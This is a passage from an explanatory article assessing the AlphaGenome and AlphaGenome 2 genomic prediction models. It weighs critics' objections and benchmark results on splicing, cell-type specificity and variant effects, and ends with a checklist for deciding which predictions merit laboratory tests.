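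One possible solution is to train on genomes from more people. *BEND 2.0* tests this with simple linear models instead of AlphaGenome. The researchers reconstructed both copies of the DNA around 557 genes on chromosome 22 in 729 people, then trained the models to predict expression. As a control, they shuffled the DNA among people from the same population and trained again. The difference between the two results shows how much a person's own sequence helps in predicting their gene expression.

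For people who weren't in the training data but genes that were, the correct DNA raised the correlation by 0.036 when the models used 1,000 letters and by 0.062 when they used 8,000. For genes in regions the models weren't trained on, the gain was practically zero. The models had learned facts about particular genes, such as which letter goes with higher expression at one position, rather than rules that apply to other genes.

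Linear models are about the simplest kind, so a large neural network might find rules that these models couldn't. But the experiment is a good test for VariantFormer and other models trained on donors' own genomes. They should have to predict differences between new people at new genes, because a model can do well at familiar genes by memorising them.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in London said that very rare variants were one of the remaining challenges because there weren't enough good data, and that the predictions weren't ready for clinics. If only one family carries a variant, researchers usually have to test it in cells to see whether the prediction was right.

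### Are the splicing data good enough?

Steven Salzberg objects that biologists disagree about which splice sites are real, and outside tests suggest that splicing is what AlphaGenome predicts best. He told The New York Times that biologists have tried for 25 years to find all the splice sites in the human genome and still have no agreed gold standard. Tests could also miss the problem, because a test based on the same flawed database used to train a model would count false sites as correct predictions.

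Experiments that measure splicing directly are the best check, because a database error can't make a wrong prediction look right in them. AlphaGenome did very well in one such experiment, on DNM1. Its score of 0.51 in another, MFASS, is better than it looks, because so few of the variants seriously disrupt splicing that random guessing would score about 0.04. AlphaGenome could not have achieved either result if errors in its training data had overwhelmed the real patterns.

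Salzberg's own research also gives some reassurance. *OpenSpliceAI provides an efficient modular implementation of SpliceAI*, which he co-wrote, describes a new version of the splicing model SpliceAI trained on a different catalogue of genes. The researchers altered the letters near 200 randomly chosen cutting points and recorded how each model's predictions changed. The median correlation between the two models was 0.857, so the choice of catalogue made fairly little difference to what they learned.

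This doesn't fully answer him, because the catalogues agree on most well-established cutting points, which will make up most of a random sample. The disputed sites tend to be those that cells use rarely or only in certain tissues. AlphaGenome also learns from RNA measurements how often cells use each site, so it doesn't rely entirely on a catalogue, but this brings in errors from the measurements. *AlphaGenome: a framework for integrated regulatory variant interpretation*, a commentary on the model, notes that tissue-specific splicing remains difficult in some contexts.

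Salzberg's objection is a good reason to doubt a prediction that a variant affects an obscure cutting point in one tissue, especially if no RNA from that tissue confirms that cells use that cutting point. But it doesn't justify his view that the model has "no value". AlphaGenome was right about the DNM1 variant, for example, even though the variant's effect is specific to the brain.

The older splicing tools SpliceAI and Pangolin did about as well as AlphaGenome on DNM1, and Pangolin did slightly better on MFASS. These results make it hard to justify Robert Goldstone's claim that AlphaGenome was poised to replace older splicing tools immediately. Goldstone, of the Francis Crick Institute, made the claim in Science Media Centre Spain's collection of reactions.

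*GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models* gives another reason to keep the older tools. It tests the sum of the scores from Pangolin and Sei (a model of DNA accessibility, histone marks and transcription factors). This combination uses only about 10,000 letters of DNA, yet it separated harmful from harmless single-letter variants in ClinVar better than AlphaGenome did. The paper suggests that AlphaGenome's advantage on this task comes largely from combining splicing with other measurements, and less from its long input.

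ClinVar is a poor test of the benefits of long input, however. Doctors mostly search for harmful variants in and near genes, so the database contains few in distant enhancers. The result is most relevant to clinical research groups studying variants close to genes. They could run the two smaller models alongside AlphaGenome and look most closely at the variants on which the models disagree.

### How AlphaGenome 2 handles cell types

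James Lee, who studies inflammatory bowel disease at the Francis Crick Institute, said the first AlphaGenome had not been "hugely useful" for his group. One reason is that a variant may affect a gene only when an immune cell is in a particular state. Macrophages, for example, which swallow microbes and help to drive inflammation, can be resting or active. A model trained mostly on data from bulk tissue and cell lines has had few examples of these differences to learn from.

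In DeepMind's own tests, AlphaGenome beat Borzoi by 14.7% at predicting how gene expression differs between cell types, according to Avsec and colleagues. But Gayoso and colleagues acknowledge that the model "struggles to distinguish closely related cell types". This is partly because its earlier layers convert DNA into a single internal summary for all cell types, and only the final layers turn that summary into separate tracks for neurons, liver cells and so on.

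AlphaGenome 2 uses information about the cell from the start. The user chooses a tissue, cell line, cell type or cell state, which the model represents as a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding then adjusts the calculations throughout the network. In simplified form, each adjustment is

new value = a × old value + b

where a and b depend on the chosen cell. If a filter detects the binding pattern of a transcription factor that is active in macrophages but not in neurons, the model can give that signal more weight for a macrophage and almost none for a neuron.

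The embedding can come from a fixed list of reference cells and tissues or from RNA measurements that the user supplies. Another neural network, called a cell encoder, converts the user's measurements into an embedding, so the model can make predictions for a cell state that wasn't in its training data. Sarah Teichmann, a co-founder of the Human Cell Atlas, considers this the model's most exciting feature because it works with few cells and requires no retraining.

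DeepMind trained the model in four stages:

1. It trained eight models on bulk and single-cell data. The new data included 3,977 tracks made by averaging single cells of the same type, from 36 human and mouse studies.
2. It froze most of each model and refined the embeddings and the layers that use them.
3. It distilled the eight models into a single student, as it had for the first AlphaGenome.
4. It froze the student and trained the cell encoder, using RNA measurements from a collection of 107 million human cells.

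The DNA still came from the reference human and mouse genomes, so although AlphaGenome 2 has learned much more about how cells differ, it has learned nothing new about genetic differences between people. Pollard's criticism therefore applies to it as well.

### What the TenK10K test shows

DeepMind's main test of AlphaGenome 2 on variants used TenK10K, a study that links people's DNA to gene expression in single immune cells. The task was to find the variants responsible for differences in expression across 28 types of immune cell. *AI能从DNA锁定致病细胞了！谷歌AlphaGenome 2帮助糖尿病癌症寻找新药靶点* (文婷, 2026) reports that AlphaGenome 2 found 30% of them, compared with 16% for the first AlphaGenome after fine-tuning on single-cell data. Both figures use a cut-off at which 90% of the variants identified are correct.

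If there were 1,000 responsible variants, AlphaGenome 2 would pick about 333 variants, of which about 300 would be correct. The first model, fine-tuned on this kind of data, would pick about 178, of which about 160 would be correct. That is a big gain for a laboratory choosing what to test, especially since the older model had the benefit of fine-tuning, but AlphaGenome 2 would still miss about 700 of the 1,000.

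文婷 also reports that the score for predicting whether a variant raises or lowers expression rose from 23% to 43%. These figures can't be ordinary accuracy, since random guessing would be right about half the time. They are probably the share of variants for which the model can predict the direction with high confidence, as in DeepMind's earlier tests on GTEx.

TenK10K is a limited test because it relies on statistics from large groups of people, not on editing one DNA letter at a time. Gayoso and colleagues say such studies don't clearly separate responsible variants from their neighbours. TenK10K also covers only immune cells from blood, so a good result doesn't guarantee the same in cells that are harder to collect, such as those in a developing embryo, where AlphaGenome 2 would be most valuable.

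No outside group seems to have published a test of AlphaGenome 2 in the first few weeks after its release. The neuron assay would be a good first test. Researchers could give the model RNA measurements from the same kind of neuron and, without training it on the assay, see how far it improves on the first model's 0.57–0.58. They could also deliberately give it the wrong cell type, such as liver cells. If those predictions matched the neuron results just as well, the extra information about the cell would be adding little to the model's accuracy.

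### Repeating the ETS2 discovery

DeepMind's bowel-disease example is more impressive as a demonstration than as a test. In 2024, Lee's group published evidence that a variant associated with inflammatory bowel disease increases the activity of ETS2, a gene that drives inflammation in macrophages. The variant is in a long stretch of DNA without protein-coding genes, about 290,000 letters from the start of ETS2. The first version of AlphaGenome often predicts poorly at that distance.

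AlphaGenome 2 reproduced the key finding in half an hour, while Lee told *Nature* that the original experiments had taken a year and a half. But the two times measure different work. The computer produced a hypothesis about a variant, a gene and a cell type, which is known to be true only because of Lee's experiments.

As with TAL1, DeepMind knew the answer before it ran the analysis. The training data very probably also included maps of accessible DNA in macrophages or similar cells, and so may have shown that this enhancer is active in them. The model would still have had to predict how the variant affects the enhancer.

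A better test would start with disease regions that nobody has explained. Gayoso and colleagues have scored nearly 7 million variants that are common or associated with traits, and predicted which enhancers control which genes in hundreds of cell types. A group like Lee's could take 20 unexplained regions, record the predicted variant, gene and cell type for each, and then edit the DNA in those cells to check the predictions. If even six or seven were correct, the model could save years of work.

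### When a prediction merits an experiment

No score is high enough to justify an experiment by itself. These questions should help a laboratory decide.

1. Does other evidence point to the variant? Good evidence includes a strong association with the disease, or a new mutation in a patient whose parents don't carry it.
2. What kind of effect does the model predict? Predictions about splicing deserve the most confidence, followed by those about promoters. For an enhancer more than 100,000 letters from the gene, look for a change in accessibility or histone marks at the variant, and use other evidence to identify the gene.
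3. Does the score stand out locally? Score the other possible single-letter changes within a few hundred letters. If dozens of them score as high, the prediction says little about this variant.
4. Is there a suitable cell? The track or AlphaGenome 2 condition should match a cell that the laboratory can grow, and the gene should be active there with at least one version of the variant.
5. Does a different kind of model agree? SpliceAI or Pangolin can check a splicing prediction, and chromBPNet can check one about accessibility if there is a version for the right cell type.
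6. Could the experiment prove the prediction wrong? If the team would blame a negative result on the choice of cells, it should find better cells first.

If the answer to the first question is a clear yes, the variant may be worth testing even when AlphaGenome gives it a low score.
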